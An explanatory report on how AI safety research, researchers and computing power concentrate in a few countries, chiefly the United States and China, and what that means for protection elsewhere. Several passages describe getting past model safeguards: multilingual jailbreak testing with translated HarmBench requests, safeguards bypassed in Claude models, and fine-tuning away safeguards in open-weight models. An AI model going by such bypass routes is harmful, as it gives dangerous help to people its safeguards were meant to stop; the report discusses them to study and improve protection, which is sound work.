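# The concentration of AI safety research in a few countries and who benefits from it

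## How safety work in one country can protect people in another

AI safety research aims to find, prevent or reduce harmful behaviour and misuse of AI systems. Companies, universities and government bodies in a few countries, above all the United States, do much of the most cited work, while people almost everywhere use the systems. How much this research protects people in other countries depends on the type of work. When a company trains a chatbot to refuse to help with cyberattacks, that training is part of the chatbot in every country where the company sells it. But someone has to test whether the chatbot also refuses in Swahili, and the test protects people only if someone acts on the result.

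Swahili is a national and official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Kenya's government testers point out in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that people depend on it in health care, education and banking. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere included Swahili in a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a much smaller test, which one independent researcher in Bengaluru ran in about two hours on a consumer computer.

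### The main terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Making one takes a great deal of compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Most developers keep the finished model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

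Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how customers use it. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name (several now use "security" instead of "safety"). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten such institutes belong to an international network and that Kenya's is the only African one.

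The Global South means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Some authors prefer "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses that term for countries in the same regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as minorities, so it reflects history as well as income.

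Authors also disagree about what "safety" covers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of capability, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) defines safety more widely, to include ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms. The number of safety papers or researchers therefore depends on the definition used.

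*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risk from deployment risk, and much of the disagreement follows that distinction. Model risk is danger from what a model is capable of, such as deceiving its users or helping someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risk is danger from how and where people use a system. Orembo's examples include a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in another country because the institutions around it are different. The two risks can overlap. A chatbot that refuses to write malware in English but writes it in Yoruba has both a dangerous capability and safeguards that fail in a local language.

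### Safeguards built into a model before release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further on examples chosen to make it safer, which is called safety fine-tuning. The developer also adds filters and monitoring. Before release, testers attack the model and its safeguards, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. When the American company Anthropic prepared its model Claude Fable 5 for release in June 2026, US agencies, the UK institute, private security organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking it, according to the company's account in Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

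A customer in Accra or Lima benefits from those hours without commissioning a test or knowing that one took place, so this route requires less of the people it protects than any other. People who never use the model can benefit too. If it refuses to help a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital benefits, wherever it is.

Safeguards built into a model in one country can fail in another, most obviously because of language. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes how practitioners in the Global South often use models "off the shelf", with filters that developers designed in English, while their users write in languages with little training data or mix two languages in one sentence. Safeguards built around other markets may not fit local habits either. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives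 the example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can weaken or remove its safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot see this happen or stop it. The people harmed as a result may live in a different country from the person who removed the safeguards.

### Methods that others can use

Researchers can also publish their prompts, the software that runs the test, and the rules for scoring answers. People in other countries can then adapt the test to a local language, run it, and report failures to whoever can fix them. The UK institute has released testing tools of this kind under the name Inspect Evals, as Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* notes.

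Gaikwad's test shows how cheap this can be. One downloadable model translated 100 harmful requests from the published HarmBench collection into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model) answered them, and a third labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability instead of safety. Llama reproduced English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. On the other 75 requests, it gave no unsafe answers in English and a handful in each of the other languages. Translation errors or mislabelling may explain part of that difference. No Yoruba speaker checked the answers that the labelling model marked unsafe, so even a test this cheap still needed someone who knows the language.

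Many people can't afford to get that far. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Speakers of languages with little training data also pay more for each unit of useful output. Because providers charge in US dollars, a fall in the local currency can leave a testing budget too small for the tests it was meant to cover.

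Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Developers decide who may examine a closed model and how deeply, and outsiders who can only send it questions cannot run tests that examine its internal workings. Test designers also have a good scientific reason for some secrecy, because a model that was trained on the test questions will score too high on them. The United Nations panel reports that designers increasingly keep their questions private, which makes scores more trustworthy but leaves less for others to reuse.

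Even a country with a safety institute may depend on others to run the tests. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared the Swahili test data. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. They note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. In their wider review of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the compute, funding and model access behind it had partial independence at most.

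Findings also have to reach someone who can fix the model. Gaikwad notes that AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so the developer may never learn of a failure in Yoruba.

### Rules that developers follow everywhere

A government with a large market can demand safety measures from any company that wants to sell there. If one version of a product costs less to maintain than two, the company may apply those measures worldwide, and people in countries that passed no law get them too. Other governments may also copy the law. When European Union standards spread in these ways, it is usually called the Brussels Effect. Okolo and Raji see it in the wide acceptance of the EU's data-protection law and, more recently, in the influence of its AI Act.

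Bengio and colleagues report that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers have signed a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office. Zambia's health ministry, for example, would benefit from such a report only if the developer changed the model for all its customers or EU officials shared what they learned. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge whether the code had made societies more resilient.

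A company can also limit its compliance to Europe, where the law applies, if separate versions are cheap enough. Other countries can copy the law, but Okolo and Raji report critics who doubt that European rules suit countries with different social norms, different economies and less capacity to enforce them. Orembo points out that transparency reports rely on working courts, data-protection authorities with real powers, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Without these, a company can publish its risks and face no consequences. Protection depends much less on local institutions when the developer changes the product itself.

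### Access to models, test results and protective tools

Some safety work, such as test results, protects people in other countries only if those who hold it share it. In November 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that users could get around its safeguards and obtain answers it should have withheld, according to Digital Watch. A regulator in a third country can use such a finding if the institutes publish it. But the institutes themselves see models before release through voluntary arrangements with the companies, and government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel.

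Models can also help protect people. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected cybersecurity defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. It was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. The case for restricting access is that attackers could use the model to find the same flaws.

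Nationality became an explicit barrier to access on 12 June 2026. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government had ordered it to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, a method the company considered narrow. It shut off both models for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. The National Law Review called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The suspension has since ended,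 but it showed that a foreign hospital or bank that relies on such a tool can lose it within a day because of a decision its own government had no part in.

High prices and a shortage of skilled people can also keep a tool out of reach. A hospital gains little from a list of software flaws if it has nobody to repair them. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

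### The argument that protection is uneven

Put as premises, the case for concern about concentration runs as follows.

1. A few countries do most of the work of making frontier models safe.
2. Some benefits of that work stay local, or their owners can withhold them.
3. The risks do not stay within the countries that do the work.
4. Therefore people in different countries have unequal protection from AI, and those in countries with little safety work of their own tend to have less.

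The United Nations panel found that evaluation expertise, compute and language data are mainly in the places where companies build AI, and that most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. It also judged the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, because countries there have fewer means to limit the damage and recover. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) argues that AI assurance, the practice of checking whether a system deserves trust, developed mainly in advanced economies and leaves many risks elsewhere unaddressed.

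The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If nearly all the benefit of safety work were built into models and held up in every language, it would hardly matter where the researchers lived. The third premise combines two claims, that harm crosses borders, as when an attacker in one country uses a model against a bank in another, and that harm arises locally, as when a clinic relies on a bad translation. Foreign safety work could do a great deal about the attacker but almost nothing about the clinic. The conclusion also doesn't settle what anyone should do, because uneven protection can still leave every country better off than it would be without the research.

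People who accept most of the premises still disagree about several things:

- how much protection comes automatically with a well-tested model, and whether it holds in other languages and settings;
- whether researchers in a few countries overlook harms that are common elsewhere, or rightly put the most catastrophic ones first;
- how far the gravest risks reach countries that build no frontier models;
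- whether wider access to powerful models would help defenders more than attackers;
- whether a seat in an international body gives a country any real influence over what others test;
- which kinds of safety capacity (the people, institutions, compute and model access needed to test systems and respond to harm) each country needs at home, and which it could share with its neighbours.

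## Where AI safety research and researchers are

The argument that people have unequal protection from AI starts from the claim that a few countries do most of the work to make frontier models safe. Several groups have counted papers, authors and staff, which allows a rough check of that claim. The United States leads in both safety papers and staff, but the size of its lead depends heavily on what counts as safety research.

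### Safety papers by country

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. It credits the United States with 11,829 articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world's total. China comes second with 6,772, or 12%. These figures imply a total of about 56,000 articles.

Research databases have no official category for AI safety, so the Emerging Technology Observatory wrote its own definition, which is roughly research that helps AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. The definition covers resistance to hostile or unfamiliar inputs, explanations of a system's decisions, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and monitoring. It mostly leaves out public policy, privacy methods and general gains in accuracy. A paper on making a medical scanner work on images from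 a different hospital and a paper on stopping a frontier model from deceiving its users would both count.

The Emerging Technology Observatory uses two models to find AI safety research, according to its *Documentation*. The first picks out articles about AI from a collection of more than 280 million, and the second identifies which of those concern safety. To build the second model, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They also wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on keywords or dates, and trained the model on the labels these rules produced. When staff checked the model against human judgement, about 73% of the articles it picked were safety research, and it found about 80% of the safety articles. Human readers also disagreed about what counts as safety research, with two readers giving the same answer on only 75% of the 256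 articles that both had marked.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of most cited | Articles per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 30% | 35 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 16% | 5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 5% | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 6% | 36 |
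| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 4% | 36 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 4% | 44 |

The "most cited" articles are the top tenth by citations in each year. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each country. The last column shows the number of articles divided by the approximate 2024 population (for example, 340 million for the United States and 1.45 billion for India).

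The United States has more than twenty times as many AI safety articles per person as India. Britain and Canada match the American rate and Australia exceeds it, so the United States leads the total partly because its population is much larger than those of other rich countries. The gap between rich countries and the rest is wider than any gap among the rich ones. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten for number of articles or for number of highly cited articles.

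India published nearly sixteen times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019. Indian articles have far fewer citations on average than American ones, partly because so many are recent. But age doesn't fully explain the gap, because only 4% of India's articles are on the list of most cited articles, which compares each article only with others from the same year. The figure is about 14% for both the United States and China. Citations measure attention from other researchers, not how well the research protects people. For example, a test in Hindi that led a company to repair its chatbot could do a lot of good but receive very few citations.

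The count also has gaps that affect countries differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac explains that the count includes only articles with an English title or abstract. The project has lost access to much Chinese-language data because of Chinese policies, so China's real total is higher by an unknown amount. The count also excludes unpublished work, such as the tests a company runs on its own models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, although both employ many safety researchers. Excluding unpublished work probably leaves out more research from the United States than from any other country.

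### Whether the American share has fallen

Earlier editions gave the United States a much larger share. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* put it at 40% of all articles and 58% of the most cited for 2017–2022. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30% and 44% for 2018–2023. The latest figures are 21% and 30%. The apparent steep decline reflects changes in the data as well as in the research.

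Before the latest edition, the project rebuilt its method for identifying each author's organisation and country. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that this added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, corrected old errors and lowered some publication counts. The project also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of its publications, spread fairly evenly across regions. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the 2019–2024 figures build on these changes.

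Rough arithmetic suggests that the changes had a large effect. The 2018–2023 edition covered about 45,000 articles, of which 30%, or about 13,500, were American. The next edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American researchers published far more than they had five years earlier, so the American total should have risen. Instead it fell to 11,829, which a real change in publishing could hardly have caused.

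Missing information also lowers the percentages. If the database lists no affiliation for an article's authors, the article counts toward the world total but not toward any country. With complete records, the American share could only be higher than 21%, though nobody knows by how much.

The growth rates are better evidence of a trend because they come from a single edition. American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest growth among the ten leading countries, while China's rose by 365%. The American lead is therefore shrinking, but the drop from 30% to 21% doesn't reliably show how fast.

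### China's larger share of AI research as a whole

China is second in safety research but first in AI research overall. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China at 35.9% of the world's AI publications in 2025, the European Union at 12.4%, the United States at 12.0% and India at 9.8%. In 2000 the United States had 27.6% and China 4.9%. The 2025 figures are provisional, because databases take time to add new papers.

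Hung's percentages are not directly comparable with the safety figures, because Hung divides each paper among its authors' countries, while the safety count includes it in full for each country. Comparing two topics within the same database avoids this problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits China with 19% of articles on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and groups of cooperating machines, and the United States with 18%. In safety, the figures are 12% for China and 21% for the United States. Missing Chinese-language papers therefore can't be the only reason China ranks lower in safety, since they are missing from both topics.

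Hung also finds that China produced nearly half of the high-impact AI papers in 2025. The citation results need more caution than the publication shares, because Hung states both that the United States had the most citations per paper throughout the period and that China overtook it around 2018 or 2019.

### A narrower count, and who pays for the work

Much of the research in the broad count has little to do with frontier models. A study of fairness in a bank's lending software, for example, can qualify. A narrower count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, placing fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in categories separate from safety. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. The largest group, with 657 papers, concerns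 interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, followed by training for alignment (457) and robustness to attack (298).

Safety papers grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (before that year's NeurIPS conference). The classification does not count papers by country, so it can't show whether the American share of this narrower field is above or below 21%, but it does identify many of the organisations and funders behind the papers.

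Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. When each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, MATS, a training programme in Berkeley, California, has 48, Mila in Montreal has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. The method favoured institutes such as Mila over companies, so the order of these three means little.

Philanthropic money is much more concentrated. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers, and the next most frequently thanked philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. A single American organisation therefore has great influence over which independent safety projects go ahead, although these figures are counts of acknowledgements rather than amounts of money.

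However, specialist safety organisations and funders account for a minority of the papers. Of the roughly 2,300 papers with available full text, about 600 had a link to an organisation or funder on a prepared list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, and could have missed more if the list was incomplete, but most of the recent growth seems to come from people outside the specialist field. If that continues, the location of safety research will depend less on a few charities and more on where AI researchers in general work.

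### How many people work on AI safety

The equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff worked at organisations focused on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists another 49 organisations, with about 500 staff, that work on policy, governance and advocacy.

The author searched the web and used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people worked there. For organisations that also do other work, the author guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Removing one entry would hardly change the total, but the duplication shows how rough the numbers are.

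Organisations based in the United States and Britain account for roughly four-fifths of the technical posts, with American organisations well ahead. The lists do not give countries, so this estimate uses each organisation's head office, which is known for most of them. The largest entries include the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, the American testing organisation METR with 31 and London-based Google DeepMind with 30. The only clearly Chinese entry among the technical groups is Yaodong Yang's team at Peking University, with 10. Neither list has an organisation recognisably based in Africa, Latin America or India.

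This concentration is far greater than in the count of papers, and some of it comes from how people were counted. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, pointed out that the list left out many Chinese groups, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. The researcher also thought it had missed many academics who work on safety without using the label, and estimated the centre's own technical staff at 18 instead of the 10 listed. Someone who tests medical software at an Indian university would be in the Observatory's count of papers but not in this headcount. The headcount is therefore a better guide to the specialist field around frontier models than to everyone who makes AI safer.

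In the spring of 2026, a contractor for MATS tried to find every AI safety organisation in the world and estimate its staff and spending. A formal report is expected later in the year. The work showed that some people hold positions at several organisations, so adding up each organisation's staff counts them more than once.

### Where leading AI researchers train and work

Much of the growth in safety research comes from outside the specialist organisations, so the movement of AI researchers in general matters too. The American think tank MacroPolo used to track this movement by studying who published at the NeurIPS conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered the 2022 conference, which accepted 2,671 papers, and treated those papers' authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, continued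 the series.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. It looks at AI research in general and has no separate figures for safety. Of these researchers, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27% in China and 46% in the United States.

China has an even larger lead in training researchers. Of the 2025 authors, 57% took their first degree in China, up 11 percentage points since 2022, and 13% in the United States. The study treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, which is not always their nationality. In 2025, 69% of researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. The United States kept 89% of those it had trained, South Korea 77% and Europe 60%.

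The United States still depends heavily on researchers trained abroad. If 13% of the leading researchers trained in the United States and 89% of those stayed, they make up only about a third of the leading researchers working there. The other two-thirds took their first degrees abroad, many of them in China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) likewise describes American strength in AI as built on Chinese talent. Movement between the two countries is still very uneven, with 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

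These figures may exaggerate the shift to China a little. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so its authors may be less select than before. The figures also leave out researchers at companies that keep their best work secret, and many of those companies are American. Even so, the change is large and fits Hung's finding that China has moved far ahead in AI publications.

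Elsewhere, Singapore's two leading universities have entered the top twenty institutions and KAIST in South Korea has risen to third, while ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the ranking. India's share of leading researchers fell by two percentage points, and no Indian institution made the ranking in either year.

### Why safety researchers gather in a few places

Jobs are probably the main reason AI safety research is concentrated in a few countries. Companies that build frontier models need people to test the models and train them to refuse harmful requests, and they hire most of these people near their main offices. Hung cites research by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that specialists in deep learning (the method behind today's leading models) and highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave universities for private companies. A country without frontier AI companies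 can train good researchers but have no jobs to offer them.

A job at a developer gives a researcher access to unreleased models and to the inner workings of closed ones, which outsiders can rarely examine. Someone who wants to study how a new frontier model behaves during training therefore has a strong reason to join the company that makes it, or an organisation the company trusts.

Newcomers also need someone to teach them. In late 2025, 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Organisations responded by hiring very selectively, which shut out promising candidates. Many people enter the field through fellowships that pair them with an experienced mentor. One of these, MATS, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Some would have done so anyway, since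 the programme chooses people who already want such a career. Mentors tend to live where the employers are, and some of the people they train become mentors there too.

Funding reinforces the concentration of research in a few countries. Foundations that want quick results often support teams they already know, and the largest philanthropic funder in the conference data is American. The size of this effect is hard to judge because most safety papers have no recorded link to a specialist funder. University salaries, government grants and company budgets must pay for much of that work.

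Pay probably draws people in the same direction, especially from universities to companies, but none of these counts compares salaries. They also can't separate the effect of pay from the effects of better computers, more interesting models or more experienced colleagues, because the same employers often offer all four.

Visa restrictions can work against clustering. The Carnegie Endowment gives two likely reasons why more Chinese graduates now stay in China: the country's AI industry has more jobs for them, and tighter American visa rules have made it harder to leave, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. China could employ many of the people who stayed because it had a large AI industry of its own. Refusing a visa to a researcher from Nairobi or Dhaka doesn't create a safety job there.

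## Where computing power and frontier developers are

Safety jobs cluster around the companies that build frontier models, and those companies need data centres full of specialised chips. Recent estimates place about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in the United States and 10% to 15% in China, though every way of counting leaves something out. American law also applies to many data centres in other countries because American companies run them.

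### A census of chips for rent

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of where in the world people could rent AI chips. It covers six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These companies group their data centres into "regions", each named after a nearby city, and customers choose which region to use. The researchers, based mainly at Oxford University, used the companies' websites and customer menus to list every region and the Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI chips) each one offered.

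The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip available there. The "Compute North" had the A100, launched in 2020, or the H100, launched in 2023, which are suited to training advanced models. The "Compute South" had nothing better than the V100, from 2017, which is suited mainly to running already trained models. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert", where these companies had no AI chips for rent.

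The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together nearly as many as the rest of the world combined. But the American regions had much newer chips. Eight of them offered the H100, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands. Apart from the two leaders, 15 places had chips suited to training, and India was the only one in the Global South. Another 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, had only the V100. South Africa was the only African country with GPUs for rent, and they were in a single region. The Compute Desert included Norway and the United Arab Emirates as well as the world's poorest countries.

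American export controls explain why no Chinese region offered the H100, but not why so few other countries had it. Experts the researchers interviewed suggested that distance matters less for training a model than for running it. A developer in Jakarta can send a training job to Virginia and wait for the result, so cloud companies had little reason to spread their best chips across countries. A voice assistant has to answer at once, so it works better with a server nearby.

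The census's main weakness is that it counts a region with a handful of H100s the same as one with thousands. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret. The experts thought American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so a count of chips would show a wider gap. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, government supercomputers, and the private clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves.

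These numbers are now three years old. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has adopted the method, and its paper *The geography of AI compute* reports that 13 members had chips suited to training and four more had chips suited only to running models. Those figures match the 2023 census for every country, so they don't measure any change since then. The OECD has since automated the work with software that queries seven cloud companies' systems directly and sorts chips into four grades, but it still cannot count the chips a company has in each place.

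A later Oxford count, which the chart site Voronoi reproduces in *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, found AI chips in 33 countries and training chips in 24, compared with 30 and 17 in 2023. Newer chips have probably reached more countries, though a change in the companies or chips surveyed could explain some of the increase.

### How much capacity each country has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. China's share had apparently risen from 20% in 2019 to 40% in 2022 before falling. The researchers warn that their data cover only a small part of the world's AI supercomputers and that the Chinese peak may not be real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models, reports that by May 2025 Germany, Japan and France, once leaders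 in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

Epoch AI has since tried another method, which tracks chips through customs records and adds those that countries make for themselves. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The earlier method, which was quite different, gave a similar American share.

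Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts the world total at 17.1 million. On these numbers China would have about 12% of the world's AI compute, or about 17% if smuggling was at the top of the range, and the United States would still be far ahead in either case.

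| What was counted | Date | United States | China | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with GPUs (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | October 2023 | 22 of 101 | 27 of 101 | Number of chips in each region |
| AI supercomputer performance (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Many machines not in the data |
| AI chips by destination (Epoch AI) | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Smuggled chips are hard to trace |
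| Data centres of every kind (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Size and purpose of each building |

The data centre counts in the last row can be misleading. Germany has 529 and Britain 523, so both rank above China, although China has far more AI computing power than either.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

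### Whose law applies to a data centre

A Kenyan hospital group might keep patient records in a data centre near Nairobi run by an American company. Kenyan law would apply because the data centre is in Kenya, and American law would apply to the company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can seek a warrant for data that an American company holds in any country. China also requires its companies by law to hand over data they store abroad. If Kenya and the United States made conflicting demands, the outcome would depend on any agreement between them, how far each could enforce its order, and which order the company chose to obey.

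*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public information to examine who ran 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. Projects run by companies from the host country made up 11% of the investment.

The researchers then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity American law could reach. They took 54% as the share inside the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, that adds about 22 percentage points, for a total of 76%.

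This total may be too low, because the researchers found no named operator for 36% of the investment. If American companies run the same share of those projects as of the others, the total rises to about 88%. It may also be too high, because public information on Chinese data centres is scarce and American companies probably run few of them. The 54% describes large data centres in general, and the American share of AI computing power is higher. If the United States has 75% of AI computing power, China has 15% and runs all of it, and American companies run 56% of the remaining tenth, American law would reach about 81%. The 56% is American companies' share of the investment in AI projects that Richardson and colleagues found. All of these estimates are well above half.

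Building a data centre at home does not guarantee control over it, because the host government shares authority with another state if a foreign company runs it. Many governments want more computing power on their own soil, and they announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* from CNAS, an American think tank. The known operators included American but not Chinese companies in 26 countries, and Chinese but not American companies in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. The United States also has influence through chips, since every AI project in the study with information on its GPUs used American designs.

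Location still gives a government some power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a country where developers train models could require an audit before training starts, and so affect which models enter the world market. A country that only runs finished models could decide which ones may operate from its data centres. One with no AI chips must rely on other means, such as rules for companies that sell to its citizens. A developer that dislikes an audit rule may be able to train its model somewhere else, so the rule is most likely to work in a country whose chips the developer cannot easily replace. At present that is mainly the United States.

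### Which countries build the models

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The data come from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models by hand, using criteria such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. A model counts for every country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so some may count more than once.

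Companies made more than 90% of these models, and universities working alone made only one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, together more than two-fifths of the year's 95. LG AI Research produced four, which largely accounts for South Korea's third place. Google's count includes Google DeepMind's work, although DeepMind has its head office in London.

"Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a small model can qualify through an original method. Only the United States and China clearly have developers at or near the frontier. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. These two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on data up to August 2026.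 American models have generally used more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cautions that American developers no longer publish the figures needed to confirm this for recent models.

Other regions have a larger share in Epoch AI's wider count, which covers all the models it has recorded. By the end of 2025, the count included 1,618 models from the United States, 849 from China and 666 from Europe and Central Asia, but only 21 from South Asia and two from Latin America. Stanford HAI notes that it included none of the smaller language models that researchers have built for sub-Saharan Africa, such as AfriBERTa and EthioLLM. These models matter for safety because people who build a model for Amharic or Hausa learn how to collect text in that language and judge the model's answers, and a safety test in the same language requires both skills.

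### What safety researchers need

The amount of compute a safety study needs depends on whether the researcher prompts an existing model, studies its internals or trains a new one.

| What the researcher has | What it makes possible | What it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop and a paid account | Testing refusals, bias, accuracy and ways around safeguards | Seeing how the model produced an answer |
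| One or a few GPUs and an open-weight model | Studying a small model's inner workings; retraining it to add or remove safeguards | Doing the same with the largest models |
| Hundreds or thousands of GPUs | Training large models in different ways to see which is safer | Examining another developer's closed model |
| A developer's permission | Studying unreleased or closed models from the inside | Publishing freely, if the developer sets conditions |

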